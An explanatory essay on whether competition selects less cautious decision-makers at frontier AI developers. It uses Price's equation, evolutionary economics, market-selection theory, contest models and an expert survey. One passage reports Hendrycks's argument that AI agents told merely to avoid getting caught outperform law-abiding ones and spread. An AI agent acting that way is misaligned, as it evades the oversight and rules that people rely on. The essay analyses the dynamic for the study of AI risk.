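# How competition selects who makes decisions about AI development and release

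## What does it mean to say that competition selects who makes decisions about AI?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them as chat assistants, coding tools and a service on which other businesses build products. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability available is called a frontier developer. Each frontier developer decides what to build, how long to test it, when to release it and on what terms. Frontier developers compete for customers, investment, computing chips and staff, and people have long worried that this competition makes AI development less careful.

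Competition could make the AI industry hastier in two ways. The first is an incentive effect, in which an industry's average behaviour changes because participants alter their own conduct under pressure. For example, a developer that fears losing customers to a rival might cut a month from its testing. The second is a selection effect, in which the average changes because some participants grow and others shrink, though none changes its conduct. If hasty developers grow and careful ones shrink, people who were already hasty make more of the decisions.

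Commentators tend to call both the incentive effect and the selection effect a race, but the two respond to different remedies. If every chief executive promised to keep to today's standards and did so, the incentive effect would stop, but the selection effect would continue because it doesn't depend on anyone lowering their standards.

### Who decides now

Influence means the share of decisions a company, group or person can determine about what AI companies build, when they release it and on what terms. Nobody holds all of it. Chief executives and their senior staff choose research priorities and set launch dates. Boards of directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Large investors pay for the next round of training and can attach conditions to the money. Cloud companies own the data centres in which many developers train and run their models, and chip makers choose whose orders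 to fill first when chips are scarce. Governments buy enough to ask for changes to a product, and as regulators they can delay or forbid one.

These parties get their influence from computing power, revenue, users, staff and access to officials. Computing power limits how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. Revenue buys more computing power and makes a company less dependent on its investors. A developer with many users sets the defaults for their everyday use of AI. Few people have experience with very large training runs, so a company that employs them can do things its rivals can't, and those staff have influence over the company because they can leave. A company with access to officials can make its case while rules are still being drafted. These advantages plausibly reinforce one another, since revenue buys chips, chips make better models possible,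 and better models bring in users. If so, a small early lead could grow into a large one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, provides some anecdotal support in its respondents' anonymous comments. One respondent from an AI start-up recalled trouble getting dedicated processors from the main cloud providers, which favoured existing large clients, many of them also shareholders. Another expected established companies to use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze new laboratories. These are individual remarks, and the panel as a whole assigned infrastructure providers a comparatively low share of responsibility for AI risks, with the highest shares going to developers of general-purpose AI and governments.

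### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later versions of an individual must resemble earlier ones (retention), and individuals with different traits must spread at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies these conditions to AI.

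Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, writes mainly about selection among AI systems. He imagines firms giving various goals and restrictions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must merely avoid getting caught, so the less restricted agent tends to perform better and spreads. This kind of selection can happen without any change in who runs the industry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the selection pressure on models after release, when developers and users can discard one that performs badly and replace it with another. The same company may own both models.

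The claim about decision-makers concerns a different population, companies and the people in them. The trait is release caution, meaning how long and on what conditions a developer holds back a model it could already sell. Variation requires that developers differ in caution. Persistence requires that the difference outlast a single product, which is likely where founders stay on, testing procedures carry over from one model to the next and managers hire people who think as they do. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) takes up an old comparison from economics between a firm's routines and an organism's genes. As Hendrycks notes, strict copying isn't necessary, and resemblance from one version to the next is enough. Differential growth requires that more cautious developers gain influence more slowly or more quickly than less cautious ones.

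Philosophers have disputed how far this reasoning applies. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, replied to Hendrycks, and Boudry's *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs* proposed animal domestication as a better analogy, because people bred dogs to be friendly and could likewise shape AI systems to be helpful. The argument continued in 2026 in an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?*. The objection applies differently to companies, because no one controls the frontier developers as a breeder controls dogs. But customers, investors and governments choose among them and could choose the careful ones, so the dispute becomes a factual one about what those groups reward.

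### Separating selection from incentives

An equation that George Price published in 1970 splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Biologists use it for inherited traits, but, as *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points out, the trait can in principle be anything. Applied to release caution it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

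- z is a firm's release delay, in months from the end of a model's testing to its release.
- w is the firm's growth factor, its influence at the end of the period divided by its influence at the start. A firm with w = 1.5 has grown by half.
- z̄ and w̄ are the averages of z and w across firms, each firm counting in proportion to its share of influence at the start.
- Δz is the change in one firm's own delay over the period.
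- Δz̄ is the change in the industry's average delay, with the end-of-period average using end-of-period shares.
- E is an average with the starting shares as weights. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is negative when firms with long delays grow more slowly than the rest.

A firm's delay at the end is z + Δz and its new weight is proportional to w, so the new average delay is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, which equals E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, turns the first term into Cov(w, z)/w̄.

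Now take three firms of equal size.

| Firm | Release delay (months) | Growth factor | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 2 | 1.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The average delay at the start is 2.0 months and the average growth factor is 1.2. The average of w times z is (0 + 2.4 + 3.6)/3, or 2.0, and w̄z̄ is 2.4, so the covariance is −0.4. Dividing this by 1.2 gives a selection term of −0.33. The average delay has fallen from 2.0 to 1.67 months even though no firm has changed its behavior. It fell because Firm A, which is as hasty as before, now has a larger share of the industry's users, chips and staff.

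Now suppose each firm also cuts its delay by half a month, while the growth factors stay the same. Firm A had no delay to cut, so it releases half a month before its testing is complete. Δz is then −0.5 for every firm, the within-firm term E(wΔz)/w̄ is −0.5, and the average delay falls by 0.83 months, to 1.17. Selection accounts for 0.33 months of that fall, or 40%, but an observer who saw only the average might attribute all of it to firms shortening their delays.

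The within-firm term gives extra weight to changes at firms that grow. The term would have been −0.21 if only A had cut its delay by half a month, and about −0.13 if only C had.

However, the within-firm term includes more than the effect of incentives. It covers every change inside firms, whether the cause is competitive pressure, a new law, a new chief executive or a lesson from an accident. Some of it may even be selection within the firm. Harré uses a version of the equation with separate terms for selection between groups and selection within them, and the same idea fits a company. Suppose a developer's product managers want no delay, its safety staff want two months, and the company settles on an average weighted by each group's say in the decision. If they have equal say, the delay is one month. If the product managers' share rises to three quarters, the delay drops to half a month,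 even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider would see that the company had changed its conduct, perhaps under pressure, but not that the balance of power among its decision-makers had shifted.

*Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) treats the equation as a way to separate selection from other influences, not as a predictive formula. If the growth factors in the example stayed the same, selection alone would take the average from 1.67 to 1.36 months in the second period and to about 0.2 after ten periods, when firm A would hold 90% of the influence. But growth factors in a young industry are unlikely to stay the same, and *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that the covariance at one moment isn't enough to calculate the average beyond the next step. The simple form of the equation also doesn't account for newcomers,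 such as a laboratory founded by people who have left another one.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Competition can select decision-makers without anyone intending harm. In the example, firm A may believe that early release helps people, and its customers may want whatever product is on sale. C's managers may be right about every danger they see, but C still shrinks. Hendrycks makes the same point about animals. A lion that kills a rival's cubs has no malice, and the behaviour spreads because lions that do this leave more offspring. Economists had applied similar reasoning to firms decades earlier.

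Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a market in which AI agents could not strategize, because they had no memory, received no feedback, and were never told how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt. Twenty agents, which ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, errors were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

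Over ten runs of each version, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money. Where tokens cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, although no rule penalised accuracy. Agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong, so charging only for length favoured less accurate agents. To test the effect of copying alone, the researchers also ran a version with no payments, in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across runs to rule out chance. The fall in the token market therefore can't have come from the copying, which leaves selection as the explanation.

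Caution about releasing models could be lost in the same way. If customers want something that cautious companies have less of, such as the newest model, caution can lose ground even if customers don't dislike it. Still, the token market was far harsher than the AI industry. By the reported averages, a typical agent began by losing about 200 units a round and had enough money for roughly five rounds, and its successor inherited instructions directly from a winning agent. Frontier developers can lose money for years while investors pay, and a failed developer isn't replaced by a copy of its most profitable rival.

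### What would make the claim false

The claim fails if differences in caution don't last. If caution depended on the particular model and not on the company, the delays in the example might be reshuffled at random among the three firms after each period. The average would then tend back towards 2.0 months, and the within-firm term would cancel the effect of selection. The claim also fails if all developers hold models back for about the same time, because selection requires differences between them. Companies could arrive at similar delays by imitating each other, and any loss of caution that followed would be an incentive effect.

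It also fails if caution has no link with growth. Price, model quality or a distribution deal might determine which developer grows, regardless of release delay. Or more careful developers might grow faster. If the careful firm C had a growth factor of 1.5 and the hasty firm A had one of 0.9, the average delay would rise from 2.0 to 2.33 months. Selection would then make the industry more careful, which could happen if, for example, large business customers paid for thorough testing.

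One hasty company that did well is not enough to establish a link between haste and growth. Three growth rates can be assigned to three firms in six orders, so there is a one in six chance that the hastiest firm grows fastest and the most careful grows slowest by luck alone. Even a real association may have another cause. A company with more chips might both release sooner and grow faster, in which case waiting longer would have slowed its growth very little. The covariance is the same whether the haste or the chips caused the growth, and Harré says that his own version of the equation involves no assumptions about causes.

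Hendrycks offers history as evidence that competition has been eroding safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that displaced such programs learn their own methods and are much harder to understand. This is a fair example of performance winning out over transparency. But competition selected a technique in this case, and careful and hasty developers alike adopted it, so the example doesn't show whether a developer that holds its models back loses ground to one that doesn't.

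### How widely experts share the concern

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method for their survey, in which experts rate a set of questions, read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel considered 24 risks from AI over three rounds between September and November 2025. It rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carry on as they are. They estimated a 7% chance with cost-effective countermeasures.

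These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and only 68 of the 272 said they knew about competitive dynamics. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns, competition was not among the five most frequent choices. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The panellists also disagreed about the remedy. One thought the industry could fairly easily make the race less intense, for example by having developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another.

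The survey defined the risk as developers or states rushing to build and deploy AI and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. That mostly describes an incentive effect, in which pressure changes how they behave, and the panel's ratings can't show whether hasty developers outgrow careful ones. A separate item, on AI concentrating power in a few hands, is closer to the question of who decides. It scored 3.47, with an 18% chance of catastrophe that fell only to 11% with countermeasures. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

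## When does a market reward firms for what they do, whatever they intend?

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the view in economics textbooks of the 1940s that firms choose whatever would bring the most profit. He argued that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, because any plan has a range of possible outcomes. If one plan earns more on average than another but could also lose far more, it makes no sense to ask in advance which of the two maximises profit.

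Alchian therefore set motives aside and looked at results. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the profit came from good judgement, imitation or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might call those drivers wise. If the petrol is moved to a different road, drivers stranded there start moving again. The pattern of traffic then changes through selection alone, with no incentive effect, because no driver has changed route.

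The argument is a problem for researchers who study firms by questioning their managers. Suppose wages rise and every manager truthfully says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up using less labour. By the same logic, AI executives could truthfully deny that competition had changed their release decisions even as the industry's average delay before release fell.

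Alchian also borrowed a warning about luck from the mathematician Émile Borel. In Borel's example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We therefore can't learn much about a company's methods from its long success until we know how many others started. This is a problem in studying AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and it's easy to forget the companies that tried to join them and failed. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

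He thought that firms imitate as well as drift. Managers who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some of what they copy may have had nothing to do with the success. If a leading developer released early but grew because it had more chips, its rivals might still copy the early release, and the industry would become less cautious because they misunderstood why the leader grew.

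### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's reply

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, because a firm that behaves otherwise loses resources and survives only if someone keeps supplying it with more. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had worked out where to grow.

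Alchian had claimed only that a firm has to be better than its actual rivals, so a firm that performs badly can still win if its rivals do worse. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that competition can't select a profit-maximising firm if there isn't one. In 1951 the economist Stephen Enke tried to link beating rivals to maximising profit by arguing that, where competition is active, only firms close to the optimum will survive in the long run.

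If Friedman is right, any caution about releases that costs a developer more than it earns will eventually disappear. If only Alchian is right, a developer can keep such caution for as long as its rivals have weaknesses that cost them as much. Alchian's version seems safer to rely on, because there are few frontier developers and all of them are improvising.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work. Friedman had allowed that a firm's conduct might come from habit or chance, but chance conduct doesn't last, so a firm's growth can't spread it. Selection also needs profitable firms to expand, which they won't do if their owners take the profits out. And a market tests a firm's habits only under the conditions that occur, so a habit that is profitable now may become unprofitable when prices change.

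### One round of Nelson and Winter's model

Sidney Winter later built these conditions into a theory with Richard Nelson. Their book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), described a firm as a bundle of routines, meaning its established ways of setting prices, hiring, doing research or testing a product. A routine's share of the industry rises or falls as the firms that use it grow or shrink. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit the book with applying Darwin's ideas to firms.

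Nelson and Winter's best-known model follows a single industry whose firms all make the same product. A round runs as follows.

1. Each firm produces as much as its capital and its current technique allow. Output is productivity multiplied by capital.
2. The firms' combined output sets the price, which falls as output rises.
3. Each firm subtracts its running costs and research spending from its revenue. What remains is its profit.
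4. Research gives each firm a chance of discovering a new technique and a chance of copying the best one in use. A firm switches only if the technique it finds is better than its own.
5. Profitable firms buy more capital, within the limits of their profits and what lenders will advance. Unprofitable ones let their capital wear out. The next round starts from the new amounts.

A simplified version with two firms shows the effect. Customers spend a total of 220 each round, whatever the price. Each unit of capital costs 1 per round to run, including research and wear, and firms reinvest all their profit. Firm X has a productivity of 1.2 and firm Y has a productivity of 1.0, and neither finds a better technique.

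| Round | Price | X's capital | X's profit per unit of capital | Y's capital | Y's profit per unit of capital | X's share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 120 | 0.08 | 100 | −0.10 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 130 | 0.07 | 90 | −0.11 | 59.0% |

Firm Y does the same thing in both rounds, but it breaks even in round 1 and loses money in round 2 because X's expansion lowered the price for both firms.

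The arithmetic is the same whether Y has older machines or uses exactly X's technique but keeps a sixth of its capital busy with safety tests. In the second case, the tests shrink along with Y, which is a selection effect. If Y's managers instead drop the tests after round 1 to match X, the price in round 2 falls to 0.83, both firms break even and Y's share stays at 45.5%. The tests then disappear from the industry at once, which is an incentive effect. A careful firm that keeps its tests therefore slows the loss of caution but loses influence.

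Nelson and Winter saw a problem with using such a process to defend Friedman, because the ranking of routines by profitability can change as market conditions change. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied this in a whole economy where firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximisers did drive out the others under reasonable conditions. But prices moved as firms grew and shrank, and if prices were sensitive enough to output, the economy could cycle without ever settling. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a different problem when profits are random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out any earnings above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive hold back more money than their owners would want.

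Frontier developers depend heavily on outside money, which changes what the market selects. Blume and Easley added investors to their 2002 model and found that firms' fortunes then follow those of the investors who favour them. Investors with mistaken expectations can keep an unprofitable firm going indefinitely, as long as their own money lasts. Whether a market drives out badly run firms therefore depends on whether it drives out the investors who misjudge them.

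### Do accurate investors end up with the money?

According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who forecast well accumulate wealth at the expense of traders who forecast badly, until prices reflect the better forecasts. Economists have proved versions of this for complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome, such as a contract that pays $1 only if a particular product fails next year.

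Suppose a product has a 20% chance of failing each year. Two investors start with equal wealth and each year put all of it into claims on "failure" and "no failure". Anne knows the true odds and splits her money 20 to 80. Bob thinks failure has only a 5% chance and splits his 5 to 95. They pay the same price for each claim, so after every year the ratio of Anne's wealth to Bob's changes by the ratio of what they staked on the outcome that occurred. In a year without a failure it's multiplied by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. In a year with one it's multiplied by 0.20/0.05, or 4. The average growth in the logarithm of the ratio is

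0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14

which means that Anne gains on Bob by about 15% a year over the long run. This average is positive for any mistaken belief Bob might hold. After ten years with two failures, Anne has 80% of their combined wealth.

But she can look foolish for a long time first. There is a 33% chance of no failure in the first five years, in which case Bob holds 70% of the money by the end of year five. Someone who ranked the two investors by their results would then conclude that the warnings about failure were exaggerated.

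Blume and Easley proved a general form of this result in 1992. Among traders who save the same fraction of their wealth, one who invests as Anne does, maximising the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome, eventually owns everything. The proof depends on somebody following that rule. Sandroni (2000) explains in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody does, the richest traders needn't be the most accurate. When he let traders choose how much to save, accurate forecasters came out ahead so long as all the traders had the same discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's.

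*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to any economy whose final allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Complete markets meet this condition. Survival in these economies depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on taste for risk, because traders give up consumption in futures they think won't happen to get more in the futures they expect. In the long run, only a trader with correct beliefs still has a claim on consumption in the future that happens. But patience can make up for mistaken beliefs, so Bob would outlast Anne if the fraction of his wealth he saved each year were more than 15% higher than hers.

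When markets are incomplete, the result can fail even if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley describe traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders then expect low returns from saving, so they spend more and save less. Their share of wealth shrinks even though they have made no mistake, and the optimists come to dominate. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), a later review by the same economists, adds that the hypothesis can also fail when consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

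Markets in AI companies look incomplete. An investor who thinks a privately held developer underrates its risks can decline to buy its shares, but usually has no easy way to bet against it. No one could expect to collect on a contract that pays out after a disaster large enough to ruin the seller. An optimist about AI safety may therefore never have to trade against someone like Anne, and could go on funding hasty developers for years.

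### When someone else bears the loss

Better markets in claims would correct investors' beliefs about their own losses, but a firm can also survive because other people bear the losses it causes. Suppose early release would earn a developer an extra $10 million and carries a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20 million, so the release does more harm than good. But if the developer has only $500 million to pay in compensation, its own expected loss is $5 million, and it expects to gain $5 million overall. A market that rewards accurate beliefs could therefore reward an investor who backs the release.

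### How competition spreads conduct that people disapprove of

The discussion so far has left out the moral views of the people who run firms. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) includes them by assuming that a firm's owner values ethical conduct and treats it as a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. When a rival cuts costs through misconduct, the market price falls, and the owner's income falls with it. He can then afford less ethical conduct, so even without greed he begins to do what he disapproves of, or he goes out of business.

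Shleifer's argument combines the incentive effect with the selection effect, in proportions that vary across his five examples. A firm that hires children can undercut its competitors, which must then hire children too or close. Parents who send their children to work also gain an advantage over parents who don't. Earnings manipulation spread during the technology bubble because it raised share prices, and young firms that depended on issuing new shares might not have survived without it. Universities took up commercial sport and research because the revenue helped them attract staff and students.

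His other two examples come closer to the question of who decides. Bribes that reduce a firm's taxes or tariffs spread among competing firms because they lower costs. But in some countries senior officials also auction the posts that let people collect bribes. An honest candidate can't afford to bid, so the posts go to those who will extract the most, and the civil service becomes more corrupt even if no individual does. Executive pay may have worked similarly during the bubble. Some managers were good at talking up their company's shares, which let the company buy others with overpriced stock. Shareholders bid for such managers even if they added nothing to profits.

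Shleifer separates what people condemn from what does harm. Child labour may be better than the alternative where that is hunger, and some bribes get small firms around unreasonable rules. The same caution applies to early release. Holding back a useful model also does harm by depriving people of its benefits, so it isn't necessarily bad when a developer loses business for doing it.

He doubts that the usual remedies do much against competition that lowers costs. Consumers may come to care who made their shoes, but in the short run most want cheaper ones, and a supplier that waits for them to change their minds will go out of business first. Regulation tends to fail where the state is weak. Moral pressure works on firms that earn more than they need to survive. Protesters can influence Nike, whose brand gives it profits to spare, but not a subcontractor with no margin. This suggests that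 a developer well ahead of its rivals can wait, and that fiercer competition would remove that freedom.

Even so, Shleifer expects competition to improve conduct in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both through what they buy and through law enforcement. He also cites Benjamin Friedman's argument that people's moral views become more inclusive and cooperative as they grow richer. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern changes in whole societies over decades, which would not help a careful firm that is losing customers this year. Both also depend on the damage done in the meantime being recoverable, as it was with inflated earnings but may not be with a serious AI accident.

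Other economists dispute how general the problem is. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) examine the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". They find that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. But it may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, the ones most likely to hold a product back at their own expense. A model by John Thanassoulis suggests that the type of misconduct also matters. Markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by finding niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Shortened testing probably provokes a weaker reaction than child labor, and there are too few frontier developers for the result to apply directly.

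### When speed beats care

Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait until it has finished testing. Releasing now is more profitable when

k > v + s × d × h

- k is the profit the developer gives up by waiting.
- v is the extra profit it earns from customers who can see that it waited and value this.
- h is the expected harm that waiting prevents.
- s is the fraction of that harm the developer would have to pay for.
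- d is the weight its owners give to a loss that comes later. It is 1 for an immediate loss and closer to 0 for a distant one.

In the example of the $2 billion accident, k is $10 million, h is $20 million and s is a quarter. If customers can't tell careful testing from careless testing, v is zero, so even with d at 1 the right-hand side is $5 million, which is less than k, and haste is more profitable. If customers could check the testing and this were worth $6 million to the developer, the right-hand side would rise to $11 million and waiting would be more profitable. If the owners also gave the harm only half weight because it would come late, the right-hand side would fall to $8.5 million and haste would again be more profitable.

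A market therefore favours speed when care is costly, buyers can't see it, and the harm falls on others or comes late. Care may not be costly if the tests also make the product work better, in which case k could be zero or negative. Late harm also gives the hasty firm time to grow, which the inequality leaves out. Bob could hold 70% of the money after five lucky years, but he still had to pay when the product failed. A developer that used those years to acquire chips, customers and staff might keep most of them after the accident, especially if other people bore the losses.

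## Are the winners of a contest more willing to take risks than the other entrants?

In the markets described so far, a firm that does slightly better than its rivals grows slightly faster. In a winner-take-all contest, the top finisher receives nearly the whole reward, so a respectable result is worth little. Start-ups come close to this. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of their total market value. When rewards are this uneven, an entrant's chance of an exceptional result matters more than its average result.

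Suppose the highest score wins a contest, and half the entrants follow a safe strategy while the other half follow a risky one. The safe strategy always scores 1. The risky strategy scores 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 the rest of the time, so it also averages 1.

| Entrants | Chance that a risky entrant wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 98% |

A safe entrant wins only if every risky one fails. With five risky entrants, the chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. Yet the typical risky entrant finishes behind every safe one two times in three. As with Borel's coin-tossers, someone who looked only at the winners would miss these failures.

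### The number of rivals

These two strategies come from *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999), which examines an old conjecture that contests such as patent races eliminate everyone except risk-takers. In the paper's main model, each player is born with a fixed choice from a set of gambles. Players from an infinitely large population meet at random in groups of equal size, and each player's gamble pays out independently. The player with the highest result in each group has as many offspring as the group has members, and the others have none. Offspring inherit their parent's choice of gamble.

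The conjecture can fail in groups of two. The risky strategy above loses to the safe one two times in three, so it dies out. But a different gamble, which pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise nothing, also averages 1 and beats the safe strategy two times in three. With only one rival, a strategy's success depends on how often it wins, regardless of the margin.

The conjecture holds in large groups because the winner almost always needs a score near the top of the range. In Dekel and Scotchmer's terms, one gamble tail-dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every score above some high threshold, and strictly more likely to exceed at least one of them. If two gambles have the same average and one is strictly riskier, the riskier one tail-dominates the other.

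For the two strategies in the table, five is the smallest group size at which risky players win more than their share whatever the mix. In a group of four, three risky players together win 70% of the time, which is less than their 75% share of the places. If half the population is risky at the start, three rounds in groups of five raise that to 75%, while three rounds in pairs cut it to 26%. The threshold would be different for other strategies, but an industry with only a handful of frontier developers could be on either side of it.

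March (1991) found a similar pattern in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* for firms whose results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Against one rival, only a firm's average matters. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many rivals the average doesn't matter. For example, if four firms have the same average but one has twice the variance of the others, its chance of finishing first is 30% instead of 25%. Its chance of finishing last is also 30%, so a firm that mainly needs to avoid last place is better off with less variability.

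March's analysis also shows when care would reduce a developer's chance of winning. Methods that make work more reliable can cut off the worst results, the best results or both. If safety testing only prevents disasters, a developer that tests thoroughly is less likely to finish last and just as likely to finish first. If the testing also stops staff from trying unusual ideas, or delays an exceptional model until a rival has a similar one, the developer is less likely to finish first, even if testing improves its average result.

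In Dekel and Scotchmer's main model, players are randomly matched in many small contests, so luck averages out. The race to lead in AI looks more like their second model, where the whole population plays a single contest and the winner's offspring all inherit its choice, apart from rare mutants. In one of their examples, one gamble pays 1 or 2 with equal chances and another pays 0 or 2. The first gamble is better, and it takes over when players compete in small random groups. In a single large contest, many players score 2 and chance decides among them, so the population spends about half its time with each gamble. A riskier gamble reliably wins such a contest only if its highest possible score is above the other's.

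Runners-up also fare worse in the contest models than in the AI industry, where a developer that comes second keeps customers and revenue and so still has influence. Players in the models never adjust how much risk they take based on their position, whereas a firm that has fallen behind may deliberately take more risk.

### Why success is weak evidence of judgement

If bold firms supply most of the winners, customers and investors may mistake boldness for skill. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a worse forecaster than someone who didn't.

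Suppose a market crashes in one year out of twenty, and a warning sign is right 80% of the time, whether or not a crash is coming. When the sign appears, the chance of a crash is still only 17%, so a careful forecaster never predicts one and is right 95% of the time. A forecaster who trusts the sign is right only 80% of the time, but only forecasters like him ever correctly predict a crash. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports a similar explanation from Fang, that irrational forecasters overreact to signals and so are more likely to make extreme predictions.

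Denrell and Fang compared their model with two laboratory experiments and with three years of professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's summary, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, forecasters who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst over the long term. Consistent with this, Halperin and Mazlish found that in average survey forecasts from 89 countries, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low. These averages can't show which individuals are reckless, but they suggest that extreme predictions tend to overshoot.

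Some of the people who now run frontier AI developers bet early that much larger models would be far more capable, which was an extreme prediction. They may have read the evidence better than everyone else, or they may overreact to promising signs in general. One correct prediction isn't enough to tell which. Someone who overreacts to promising signs might also overreact to a reassuring safety test when deciding whether to release a model.

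*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) gives a second reason for doubt. The website The Doctor Will See You Now describes the paper's experiment, in which five million players, almost certainly simulated, each played 50 rounds. Each player first drew a level of skill and a level of dependence, which was how much one round's result affected the next. The players with the most successes were often less skilled than those just below them.

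Suppose an able player wins 80% of rounds, each independent of the last. Her chance of winning fifty in a row is about 1 in 70,000. A mediocre player wins only half his rounds on average, but each win or loss has a 95% chance of repeating, so his chance of winning fifty in a row is about 1 in 25. Forty wins out of fifty would therefore be better evidence of skill than fifty straight wins, which are a sign of strong dependence between rounds.

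Pop music shows a similar pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only 40 to 45 on average. Those that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. It is less clear whether the same is true of companies. In *Exceptional Performance*, an outline for a student project, Denrell and Liu proposed testing the idea on firms' long-run results and suggested Microsoft as a possible example.

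If an AI developer's advantages reinforce one another, its results depend strongly on its earlier results. A long lead is then poor evidence of whether the leader judges risks well or badly.

Investors may not make this allowance. In a large randomised experiment, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021, *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*) showed people examples of successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. The participants then bet on a new firm. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still misled them. If investors judge AI founders in the same way, a few famous gambles that succeeded could lead them to fund founders who merely resemble the winners.

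### When the most optimistic developer decides

The least cautious judgement can prevail even if nobody is especially willing to take risks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a case in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if it seems to. The action therefore happens whenever at least one of them thinks it worthwhile, even if they all mean well and most have correctly judged it harmful.

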